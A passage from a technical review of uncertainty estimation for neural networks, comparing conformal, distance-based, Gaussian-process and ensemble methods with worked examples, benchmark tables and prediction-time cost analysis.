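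Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Monte Carlo dropout in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*. Their method takes the range between two quantiles of the dropout outputs, such as the 10% and 90% quantiles for an 80% target. It then tries wider and narrower pairs of quantiles on a calibration set and keeps the pair that gives the desired coverage. They tested it with an 80% target on five datasets with 20 repetitions each, using 562 training, 188 calibration and 250 test cases.

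| Dataset | Coverage, dropout alone | Coverage, conformalized | Width, dropout alone | Width, conformalized | Width, CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 67% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Kernel | 53% | 77% | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Superconductors | 45% | 80% | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Blog | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Popularity | 68% | 81% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Calibration largely corrected dropout's coverage, but its intervals were then wider than CQR's on every dataset and the widest of the five methods tested on Kernel and Blog. CQR covered 80–81% on four datasets but only 74% on Popularity, so its width can't be compared fairly there. Nava and colleagues point out that their method, unlike CQR, can change its coverage target without retraining.

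The 77% on Kernel may reflect a limit of the design, since a range between two quantiles of the dropout outputs cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest outputs. If even the widest possible range contains too few calibration answers, no pair of quantiles reaches the target. Dividing the error by the spread avoids this limit because the multiplier can be as large as necessary.

The comparison with constant-width conformal prediction is less trustworthy. Nava and colleagues report that this method's coverage was 87% on Concrete and 85% on Kernel. With 188 calibration cases and no ties, its average coverage should be 80.4%, and differences this large over 20 repetitions are very unlikely to be chance. This suggests an implementation problem that would also make the method's intervals too wide.

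### Are interval methods distribution-free?

Choi and colleagues classify interval methods as not distribution-free, but whether this is correct depends on what the term means. They use it for methods that do not assume that the answers follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. Under this definition, the three interval methods they name, quantile regression, LUBE and conformal prediction, are all distribution-free.

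In statistics, "distribution-free" often has a stronger meaning, that a guarantee holds for every data distribution. Learned quantiles and bounds are not distribution-free in this sense because they have no finite-sample guarantee. Conformal prediction is distribution-free for marginal coverage, given exchangeability. Exchangeability is itself an assumption about the distribution, but it restricts how the cases relate to each other and leaves the distribution of each case open.

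A stricter standard would also count against Choi and colleagues' proposed method. They show that its score tracks the noise level, but only by assuming that the noise is Gaussian. When a user has no fixed error tolerance, they recommend flagging inputs whose score exceeds the 95th or 99th percentile on a validation set. The share of future inputs flagged this way is predictable only if those inputs resemble the validation set. The "no" for interval methods is therefore wrong by the paper's own standard, and by the stricter standard it is right only for the learned methods.

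### What the family reports at A to D

Suppose A, B and C each supply a third of the calibration data, the two peaks at C have standard deviations of 0.5, and the networks fit well. The table shows ranges with a 90% target and the share of answers each covers. The last column uses a two-component mixture and takes the negative of its predicted density as the conformal score, so the range contains every value whose density is above a common threshold.

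| Input | Quantile regression | Conformal, constant width | Conformal, density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mean ± 1.6 (90%) | mean ± 5.4 (100%) | mean ± 2.0 (95%) |
| B | mean ± 4.9 (90%) | mean ± 5.4 (93%) | mean ± 3.8 (80%) |
| C | −5.6 to 5.6 (90%) | −5.4 to 5.4 (77%) | within 1.0 of −5 or +5 (95%) |
| D | depends on how the quantiles extrapolate | prediction ± 5.4, coverage unknown | depends on how the mixture extrapolates |

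Quantile regression looks best at A and B only because the table assumes a good fit, which the method can't guarantee. Both conformal columns average 90% coverage over A, B and C whether or not the network fits well. The density score is the only method that leaves out the empty middle at C, but its short ranges come with low coverage at B. If the user can identify the three kinds of input in advance, calibrating each separately gives 90% coverage at all three.

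Constant-width conformal prediction gives the same interval width at D as at A, but the coverage guarantee doesn't apply at D because no calibration cases come from there. Weighted conformal prediction would give D an infinite interval if its weights reflected the lack of similar calibration data.

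## Similarity-based methods and distance from the training data

For an input like D, far from every training example, the methods described so far report a spread, variance or range that depends mostly on how the network extrapolates. A similarity-based method instead measures how far the input is from the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with "two moons", a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. The members of a deep ensemble all separated the crescents with nearly the same diagonal line, so they agreed confidently even in places with no data. The distance-based network was confident only near the crescents.

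### Reading a score from feature space

A classifier's last layer computes the class scores from a feature vector f(x), which often has several hundred entries. Similarity-based methods compare a new input's feature vector with those of the training examples.

**Mahalanobis distance** works with any trained classifier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it as follows:

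1. Run the training set through the network and average the feature vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the deviations of the feature vectors from their class means.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean, d_c² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
4. Use the smallest of these distances as the score.

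The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. If familiar features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as half a unit in the first direction and five units in the second.

Lee and colleagues have a reason to expect roughly Gaussian features within each class. If class c has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, its log density at a feature vector z is, up to a constant,

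−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule converts the Gaussian densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, so the class probabilities are a softmax over linear scores, which is what an ordinary classifier computes. But a softmax can also fit classes that are not Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports a normality test on a network's features that rejected a Gaussian distribution for each class.

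The term that cancels contains the information about distance. Suppose two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and unit covariance.

| Feature vector | Probability of the likelier class | Distances to the two means | Density of training features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 4 and 0 | 0.080 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.022 |
| (2, 6) | 0.5 | 6.3 and 6.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (10, 0) | 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 and 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

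The softmax gives (2, 0) and (2, 6) the same class probabilities because moving at right angles to the line between the class means does not change its output. It gives one class a probability close to 1 at (10, 0), although only one example in 66 million lies at least 6 units from its class mean. The point (2, 0) is ambiguous but not unusual, since about 14% of examples lie at least 2 units from their class mean.

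These figures apply to two features, but with 512 independent features of unit variance, a typical example lies about 23 units from its class mean. Users therefore set the cutoff from data, for example at the 95th percentile of distances for held-out familiar inputs.

**Nearest-neighbor distance** avoids the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest training vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. On the same network, this gave a lower average false-positive rate than Mahalanobis distance, although Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD datasets. Sun and colleagues consider the scaling essential, but it discards the vector's original length. In the example, (4, 0) and (10, 0) both become (1, 0), so an extreme outlier would score as a perfect match.

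**Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ)**, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, builds distance into the classifier. It replaces the softmax layer with a learned matrix W_c and a reference point e_c, called a centroid, for each class. The score for class c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the length of e_c and σ is a length-scale that the user chooses. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. Training pushes K_c towards 1 for examples of class c and towards 0 for the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's mapped features. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c, and a low maximum signals uncertainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores can all be close to zero, which means that no known class fits.

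**Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU)** keeps the softmax layer and adds a density model after training. Mukhoti and colleagues fit one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, and sum their densities at f(x), weighted by class frequency. DDU treats low density as epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. It needs both because the mixture that best describes feature density generally doesn't give the best-calibrated class probabilities. Posterior networks also use feature density, but convert it into Dirichlet evidence.

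### The energy score does not measure distance

Choi and colleagues list the energy score as a similarity-based method. The score is log Σ_c exp(z_c), where the z_c are the class scores, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more familiar input. (The energy is the negative of this score.) The formula uses no training examples, class means or density model.

The probabilities in the table follow exactly from scores of 0 for the left class and 4x₁ − 8 for the right class, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate. With these scores, the energy formula gives 0.69 at both (2, 0) and (2, 6), 8 at the right class mean, and 32 at (10, 0), so the extreme outlier looks more familiar than a typical member of the class.

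Subtracting ½(x₁² + x₂²) from both scores would turn the result into the log density, up to a constant, without changing any class probability. But the loss in ordinary training depends only on these probabilities, so adding the term would not reduce it. A last layer that is linear in these features also couldn't compute the term.

The energy score can still work in practice if a network's scores happen to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. When Mukhoti and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN digits, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy and 0.979 for feature density. The energy score fits better with the distributional family because it summarizes the outputs that a classifier converts into its predicted distribution.

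### Gaussian processes on the features

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points are strongly correlated. A common choice makes the correlation between feature vectors z and z′ equal to exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length-scale. If the function's prior variance is 1 and there is one noise-free training point at distance d, the remaining variance is

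1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

This is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Far from all the data, the variance returns to its prior value.

Exact Gaussian process calculations require a lot of computation for large datasets because they use a matrix with one row and column per training example. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that use approximations to put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the correlation function with a fixed set of random features and fits a Gaussian to the output weights. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) summarizes the training set with fewer representative points, called inducing points.

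*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which performs three operations in each training step. An ordinary gradient update changes the weights, a normalization limits how far each hidden layer can stretch distances, and a final update records which directions in the random-feature space the training data have covered. At prediction time, SNGP needs one forward pass and a small extra calculation for the variance.

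SNGP and DUE are close to the distributional methods because they output a mean and a variance for each class score in a single pass. However, a mean-and-variance network learns its variance from its errors on the training answers, while much of the variance in SNGP and DUE depends on where the training inputs lie. Gillis and Trappenberg group SNGP with methods that modify only the last layer, and DUE with DUQ and DDU, although SNGP and DUE both use a Gaussian process.

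A later version of the SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that distance from the decision boundary and distance from the training data are equally important. SNGP's averaged prediction combines them. For two classes, a standard approximation to the average probability is

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the score, and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 with no variance and 0.65 with a variance of 100. As with an ensemble, an averaged probability near 0.5 can therefore reflect either ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

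### From distance to ignorance

Three premises connect a distance score to a claim about the reliability of a prediction:

- The features preserve the differences between inputs that matter.
- Predictions far from the training data are unreliable.
- Predictions near the training data are reliable.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example that challenges the claim about distant inputs. Suppose the answer depends only on the sign of one feature, x₁, and not on a second feature, x₂. If both features usually lie within a few units of zero, the input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual, but a network that has learned to ignore x₂ will still predict correctly. A doctor would want a warning if x₂ were a patient's test result, but the network would be right to ignore x₂ if it were the temperature on a distant planet. The training data alone do not determine which kind of feature x₂ is.

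Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, give conditions under which nearness does limit the error in regression. Suppose the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the network's prediction by at most M. Going from a training input x₀ to a new input x then gives

error(x) ≤ error(x₀) + (L + M) · distance(x, x₀).

This follows because the error can grow only if the true answer or the prediction changes. If L and M are both 3 and the known error is 0.2, the error is at most 0.8 at a distance of 0.1 and at most 30.2 at a distance of 5. Known errors are therefore less reassuring at greater distances, although the error at a distance of 5 could still be zero. In classification, the true label jumps at the boundary between classes, so its rate of change has no such limit there.

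Input C shows that predictions near the training data can be unreliable. C has plenty of training examples around it, so a good distance score rates it as familiar, but the best single prediction, the mean, misses every answer by about 5. More data nearby would make C look even more familiar without reducing this error. The inequality doesn't apply here because it assumes each input has one fixed answer. The answer also varies at B, so distance doesn't measure the noise there either.

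DUQ is a partial exception in classification. Its score drops when an ambiguous digit falls between two class centroids, even if the training set contains many similar digits. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate this ambiguity from unfamiliarity. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, accordingly treats DUQ's score as total uncertainty and does not decompose it.

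Ignoring noise is useful when choosing which inputs to label. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool of 60,000 ambiguous digits and 1,000 clear ones. The network reached 70% test accuracy with 240 labels when they selected digits by DDU's feature density, but peaked at about 50% when they used softmax entropy. Ambiguous digits tend to have high entropy, so they were favored for labeling even though the network learns little from their labels.

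### Feature collapse

The premise about features can fail because classifiers benefit from discarding information. A network that separates cats from dogs can discard anything in a picture that doesn't help with that task. If this leaves a bird with the same feature vector as a typical cat, no distance or density score can detect the bird. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features "feature collapse".

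The usual remedy is to make distances in feature space reflect distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between two inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing a feature vector. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

**A gradient penalty** pursues this during training. DUQ adds the term

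λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

to its loss, which discourages the output from being either too sensitive or too insensitive to the input. A version that penalized only excessive sensitivity did not improve the uncertainty on two moons. With the full penalty, DUQ's AUROC for detecting SVHN digits rose from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2% and the time per pass through the data rose from 27 to 103 seconds. The benefit was smaller for a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. AUROC rose from 0.948 to at most 0.955, and strong penalties lowered it.

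Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for these gains speculative. The penalty controls one gradient direction at each input, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the network could in principle still ignore changes in all the other directions.

**Spectral normalization** needs less computation and is the method that SNGP, DUE and DDU use. It divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, so that the layer can't increase distances by more than a chosen amount. This gives a lower bound as well if the network has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes x + g(x) and g stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, then by the triangle inequality

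(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten such layers, the network can shrink some distances to about a thousandth of their original size and stretch others about 58-fold. It cannot map two different inputs to exactly the same point, but it can still place unfamiliar inputs very close to familiar ones.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's gradient penalty with a network whose design sets both bounds directly, so they are guaranteed to hold. However, d is still usually the distance between pixel values, and shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change that distance more than replacing a small but important object.

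Other methods make the features more informative without preserving a particular distance. Some train the network to reconstruct its input. Others use contrastive learning, which teaches the network to match altered versions of the same image or different images of the same class. Sun and colleagues found that contrastive training reduced the average false-positive rate of their nearest-neighbor score from 29% to 11%.

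The network's architecture also matters. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on unusual photographs, using networks trained on ImageNet. DDU did better than an ensemble's mutual information when used with two residual networks, but worse with VGG-16, which has no residual connections and gave DDU an AUROC of only 0.517.

### Does distance predict errors?

A score can detect an unfamiliar dataset without indicating which predictions are right. Postels and colleagues tested whether the scores could separate correct predictions from wrong ones as conditions gradually changed. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

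They also tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. One test used corrupted street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and another used a driving simulator in which they varied the time of day and the rain. The table shows AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions, averaged over five runs. The MIR method trains the network to reconstruct its input and then fits a density model to the features.

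| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
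| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density score did worse than softmax entropy on all four tests, and in the driving simulator it was worse than chance. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy consistently, although in their results it did so on the other three tests and was marginally behind in the simulator. They attribute SNGP's advantage to deriving uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, whereas density scores ignore the prediction.

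AUROC measures only ranking, although Postels and colleagues call this a test of calibration. The test is also somewhat unfair to DDU as a complete method because it scores density alone, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues use density to decide whether to trust the softmax and then use softmax entropy to find ambiguous inputs. In their experiments with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, density detected corruption better than the other single-pass scores did. These results are compatible because a corrupted image can be unfamiliar and still easy to classify.

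A stronger distance constraint did not reliably help either. Postels and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with different regularization strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. The rank correlation between regularization strength and the quality of the error ranking was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.43 for DDU and 0.61 for SNGP. It was 0.96 for MIR, which doesn't try to preserve pixel distances. Postels and colleagues suspect that pixel distance is not a meaningful measure of how different images are.

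Later work helps explain DUQ's training problems but does not overturn the main finding. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to DUQ's loss function, and Postels and colleagues attribute it to noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) suggests that the gradient penalty may be the cause. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalization and carefully tuning the settings produced a usable model, but DDU was still more stable and had better final results.

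Evidence on segmentation is mixed. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports that DDU outperformed other well-known methods on photographs from the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, but that experiment used a different network and different data.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DDU and DUE among the best methods for OOD detection and describe them as needing little computation. Choi and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.910 for nearest-neighbor distance on CIFAR-10 detection tests, compared with 0.894 for the better version of their own method. These findings support using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than predicting errors.

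Better features may not close the gap. Postels and colleagues also tested a density method with extensive contrastive pretraining. Its classifier was the most accurate in the comparison, but its scores for ranking errors on corrupted images, 0.794 for CIFAR-10 and 0.750 for CIFAR-100, were close to those of plain softmax entropy.

### Regression without class means

Choi and colleagues object that similarity-based methods do not extend naturally to regression. This is true of Mahalanobis distance to class means and of DUQ, which need classes. But nearest-neighbor distance needs only feature vectors, and a density model can describe all the features together without dividing them into classes. Gaussian processes are simpler for regression than for classification, because Gaussian noise gives an exact formula for the mean and variance, while classification requires a further approximation.

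In regression, distance must also be converted into the units of the prediction, because a distance of 6 in feature space doesn't indicate whether the prediction could be wrong by a millimeter or a meter. A Gaussian process converts distance into a variance through its correlation function and prior variance, so the result depends on both choices. Other methods learn the conversion from the target values or errors of similar examples.

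Kabir, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Aware Neural Network from Similarity and Sensitivity*, start with one network that predicts the answer and another that predicts the size of its error. For each training example, they measure how sensitive both outputs are to each input variable. They then look for similar examples, allowing only small differences in the variables that matter most. The answers of these examples give an initial range, which tends to be too wide, so another network corrects it. A final network learns to output the corrected range directly, so the method doesn't need to search for similar examples at prediction time.

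This method can detect noise because it uses the answers of nearby examples as well as their distance. At C, those answers would lie near −5 and +5, so the range would be wide. Where there are few similar examples, the range is based on little evidence, so Kabir and colleagues also train a network to output the local density of the data. Their similarity measure uses the original input variables, so it avoids feature collapse, but it would be hard to apply to images.

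GeoQ, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, estimates the errors of networks that imitate scientific simulations. It starts from the inequality above but replaces the unknown rates of change with a learned correction:

1. Hold out one region of the training data, train an auxiliary network on the rest, and measure its errors in the held-out region. Repeat this for other regions.
2. For each held-out example, record how much its error exceeds the average error of its nearest training examples.
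3. Train a network to predict the 95% quantile of this excess from the example's position relative to its neighbors.
4. For a new input, add the predicted excess to the average error of its nearest training examples.

The held-out regions simulate D, but their true answers are known. GeoQ also flags a new input if its position relative to the training data is unlike any in this exercise.

Nguyen and colleagues tested GeoQ on a curve with training data between 0.25 and 0.75 and test inputs between 0 and 1. GeoQ's bounds covered 80% of the errors overall, compared with 49% for both a deep ensemble and split conformal prediction. They covered every error on the 58% of inputs that GeoQ classified as well supported, which implies only about 53% coverage on the rest. GeoQ's warning that an input was poorly supported was therefore more dependable than its estimate of the error's size. A Gaussian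 process, a distance-based method that predates deep learning, had the highest coverage on this smooth curve, at 100%, partly because its predictions were much more accurate.

That warning does not always appear when coverage is too low. In a weather-forecasting test, GeoQ classified all the test inputs as well supported, but its coverage was 90% instead of the intended 95%. The results also depend on how the user divides the data. On a chaotic physical system, coverage was 55% with two held-out regions, 87% with five and 81% with twenty. Too few regions leave the auxiliary networks with little training data, while too many make the held-out examples too similar to the remaining data. Measuring distance in the network's feature space instead of on the raw inputs raised the correlation between estimated and actual errors on this system from 0.41 to 0.49.

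Choi and colleagues' "no" in the task-agnostic column is therefore too broad.

### What the family reports at A to D

Suppose again that A, B and C each supply a third of the training data and that the models fit well. The Gaussian process has a single noise constant, and the ranges computed from similar examples have a 90% target.

| Input | Distance or density score | Gaussian process on the features | Range from similar examples |
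|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | standard deviation 3.4 | mean ± 1.6 |
| B | familiar | standard deviation 3.4 | mean ± 4.9 |
| C | familiar | standard deviation 3.4 | −5.6 to 5.6 |
| D | unfamiliar, if the features have not collapsed | above 3.4, up to a limit set by the prior | little or no evidence |

The Gaussian process has the same weakness as basic dropout at A, B and C because it uses one noise constant for all three. Adding a separate variance output would fix this. A model with both this output and a distance score would give standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 for the familiar inputs and a warning at D, much as DDU pairs softmax entropy with feature density in classification. The warning would not indicate how large the error at D might be. The Gaussian process does give a number there, but the upper limit of that number depends on a prior variance that someone chose or fitted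 to data from elsewhere.

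## What each family costs at prediction time

A distance score needs one forward pass and an ensemble needs several, but whether similarity-based methods use fewer resources than sampling depends on which resource matters. **Computation** is the arithmetic per prediction, which largely determines energy use. **Delay** is the time until the answer arrives, and it need not rise with computation if the hardware does the extra work in parallel. **Memory** is the space needed for the network's weights and intermediate results. **Stored data** is anything else that must accompany the network, such as feature vectors from the training set.

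Training and calibration add work that is done only once. An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, while most dropout, distributional and similarity-based methods need about one. Gillis and Trappenberg estimate that a variational network needs about two. Conformal prediction needs labelled calibration cases that the user cannot also train on, and one forward pass for each of them.

### Cost formulas

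Let C be the number of multiplications in one forward pass, P the number of weights, d the length of the feature vector, K the number of classes and N the number of stored training examples. The table lists what each method adds to a single plain network. The last column gives the extra computation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with C ≈ 560 million, d = 512, K = 10, N = 50,000, five ensemble members and 50 dropout passes.

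| Method | Extra multiplications | Extra numbers stored | Extra computation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M | (M − 1)·C | (M − 1)·P | 400% |
| Dropout with T passes | (T − 1)·C | none | 4,900% |
| Variance output, or a second quantile | d | d | under 0.001% |
| Conformal, constant width | none | 1 | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | d² + K·d | d² + K·d | 0.05% |
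| Density with one covariance per class | K·d² | K·d² | 0.5% |
| Nearest neighbors, full search | N·d | N·d | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis formula assumes that the program rescales the feature vector once and compares it with class means rescaled in advance. Evidential regression adds 3d multiplications because it has four outputs instead of one. A conformal wrapper adds almost no computation to the method it wraps, so a conformalized ensemble takes about as much computation as the ensemble alone. A weighted conformal wrapper also has to store all its calibration errors and compute a weight for each new input.

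Nearest-neighbor search needs little arithmetic but a lot of storage. In the example, it stores 25.6 million numbers, more than twice the network's 11.2 million weights.

### Measured times on a graphics card

Choi and colleagues timed out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods on a single NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They did not time evidential or interval methods.

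| Method | Delay per image (ms) | Peak GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.15–0.20 | 227 |
| Energy score | 0.16–0.33 | 227 |
| Choi and colleagues' own method | 0.19 | 226 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.20–0.36 | 228 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.25–0.38 | 577 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.51–0.66 | 227 |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 1.6–1.8 | 227 |

The ensemble did five times the baseline's computation in about twice the time. Choi and colleagues don't explain this, but a fixed overhead per image would explain it. A fixed 0.14 ms plus 0.03 ms per pass gives 0.17 ms for the baseline, 0.29 ms for five networks and 1.64 ms for 50 dropout passes, all within the measured ranges. The overhead probably includes moving images to the card and starting the calculations. If this is right, over 80% of the baseline's time went on something other than running the network, and the ensemble's five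 passes did take five times as long as the baseline's single pass.

The delays are probably averages over batches as well. Choi and colleagues measured batches of 1 and 64 images, and 0.03 ms is too short for a single image processed alone, because the graphics card has to start dozens of small operations one after another. A vehicle that processes one camera frame at a time would have a longer delay per frame, and the ratios between methods could differ.

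Nearest-neighbor search was slower than the ensemble even though it needs only about 5% more arithmetic than the baseline. It added about 0.4 ms, equal to the time for 13 forward passes at the estimated rate. A likely reason is that the search ran on the CPU, since peak GPU memory matched the baseline's even though the stored features would occupy about 102 MB. Searching on the GPU, or using an approximate search that checks only part of the store, could be much faster, so this result reflects the implementation more than the method.

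The ranges also show how noisy the timings are. The energy score only applies a short formula to ten class scores, but its upper figure is 0.33 ms, well above the baseline's. Differences smaller than that gap are hard to interpret, including the one behind Choi and colleagues' claim that their method had the lowest delay.

These results also cast doubt on the "real-time" column in their comparison of the four families, which has a "no" for sampling and a "yes" for similarity. At 0.38 ms per image, the ensemble handles about 2,600 images a second, and dropout with 50 passes still handles about 600. On this card, the ensemble's extra memory use is more noticeable than its extra time. Memory use rose by 350 MB, about 180 MB of which is the weights of four more networks.

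### Small devices and large models

A microcontroller has little parallel hardware, so each extra pass usually takes about as much time and energy as the first. In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) measured the energy a microcontroller uses for single passes when classifying heart recordings. They compared dropout and ensembles with a similarity-based filter called Deep SVDD, a small separate network trained to map acceptable recordings close to a fixed point. The filter rejects recordings mapped too far from that point, and the classifier runs only on the rest.

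If E_f is the energy of the filter, E_c that of one classifier pass and r the share of recordings rejected, the average energy per recording is

E_f + (1 − r)·E_c,

compared with T·E_c for T dropout passes. The filter uses less energy than sampling whenever

E_f / E_c < T − 1 + r.

When the filter rejects 20% of recordings, it can use up to 4.2 times the energy of one classifier pass, and the system still uses less energy than running five passes on every recording. If E_f is below r·E_c, the system uses less energy than a classifier with no uncertainty estimate. Transmitting rejected recordings to a doctor also takes energy, so if the device does this, a filter that rejects more recordings loses part of its advantage.

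With a narrow classifier on the ordinary processor, the filter system used an estimated 1.93–6.99 millijoules (mJ) per recording, the ensembles 8.76–17.51 mJ and dropout 52.53 mJ. Each method was at the setting that gave its best test accuracy. With ten-second recordings taken around the clock, dropout would use about 454 joules a day, or 17% of a 200 mAh battery at 3.7 volts, and the filter system would use between 0.6% and 2.3%. Ibrahim and colleagues obtained the sampling figures by multiplying the measured energy of one pass, so they assumed that energy use rises in proportion to the number of passes and did not test this.

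A method that needs only a single pass can still require a large network. DUQ has a separate matrix for each class, and Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) report in *QUTE* that this gives a ResNet for CIFAR-10 ten times as many parameters. This makes DUQ too large for devices with only kilobytes of memory.

With a large model, the forward passes take up nearly all the computation, and any fixed overhead per input becomes negligible. A network with 7 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, needs about 7 billion multiplications per pass and 14 GB of memory. An ensemble of five needs 70 GB, which may require several graphics cards. If the features have 4,096 entries, a Mahalanobis score adds about 17 million multiplications, or 0.2% of a pass. A full search through a million stored examples adds 4.1 billion, or 59%, and another 8 GB of memory. The gap between ensembles and single-pass scores is therefore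 much wider here than in Choi and colleagues' timings, and it grows further for methods that sample whole answers from a language model.

### Cheaper ways to sample

Some methods reduce computation during training but not at prediction time. Snapshot ensembles save several versions of one network during a single training run, but prediction still takes one pass per version. *UQ-SHRED* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains one network with random noise as an additional input and runs it repeatedly with fresh noise. This avoids storing several networks, but prediction still takes one pass per noise sample.

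**Sharing layers** does reduce the computation at prediction time. If the members share a fraction s of the network's computation, M members cost

C·(s + M(1 − s)).

Five members that share 80% of their computation require the equivalent of 1.8 forward passes instead of five. Last-layer ensembles share everything except the output layer, so each additional member adds only K·d multiplications. However, all members use the same features, so feature collapse affects every one of them.

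The output layers can also learn nearly the same function. To counter this, Ghanathe and Wilton attach temporary outputs at different depths of the network during training. Before each batch, they copy weights from each temporary output to one of the final outputs, so that the final outputs inherit different behavior. They delete the temporary outputs after training. In one network, the final outputs added about 8,200 parameters, compared with 397,000 for an earlier design that keeps its intermediate outputs. Delay on a microcontroller fell by 31% on average.

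**Masksembles** replace dropout's random masks with a fixed set. Reducing the overlap between masks takes the members from nearly identical to sharing few units, so the user can choose a point between dropout and a full ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg list the method as needing one training run and one pass per mask. Because the masks are known in advance, software can in principle skip the units that each one removes.

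**Packed ensembles** divide every layer into groups with no connections between them, so that M narrow networks run in parallel as a single network. If each member has α/M of the original network's width, it has about (α/M)² of the weights, and the whole ensemble has about α²/M times as many weights as the original. With four members and α = 2, the ensemble has about as many weights as the original network.

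**BatchEnsemble** gives all members one shared weight matrix W and lets each member rescale it. Member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ),

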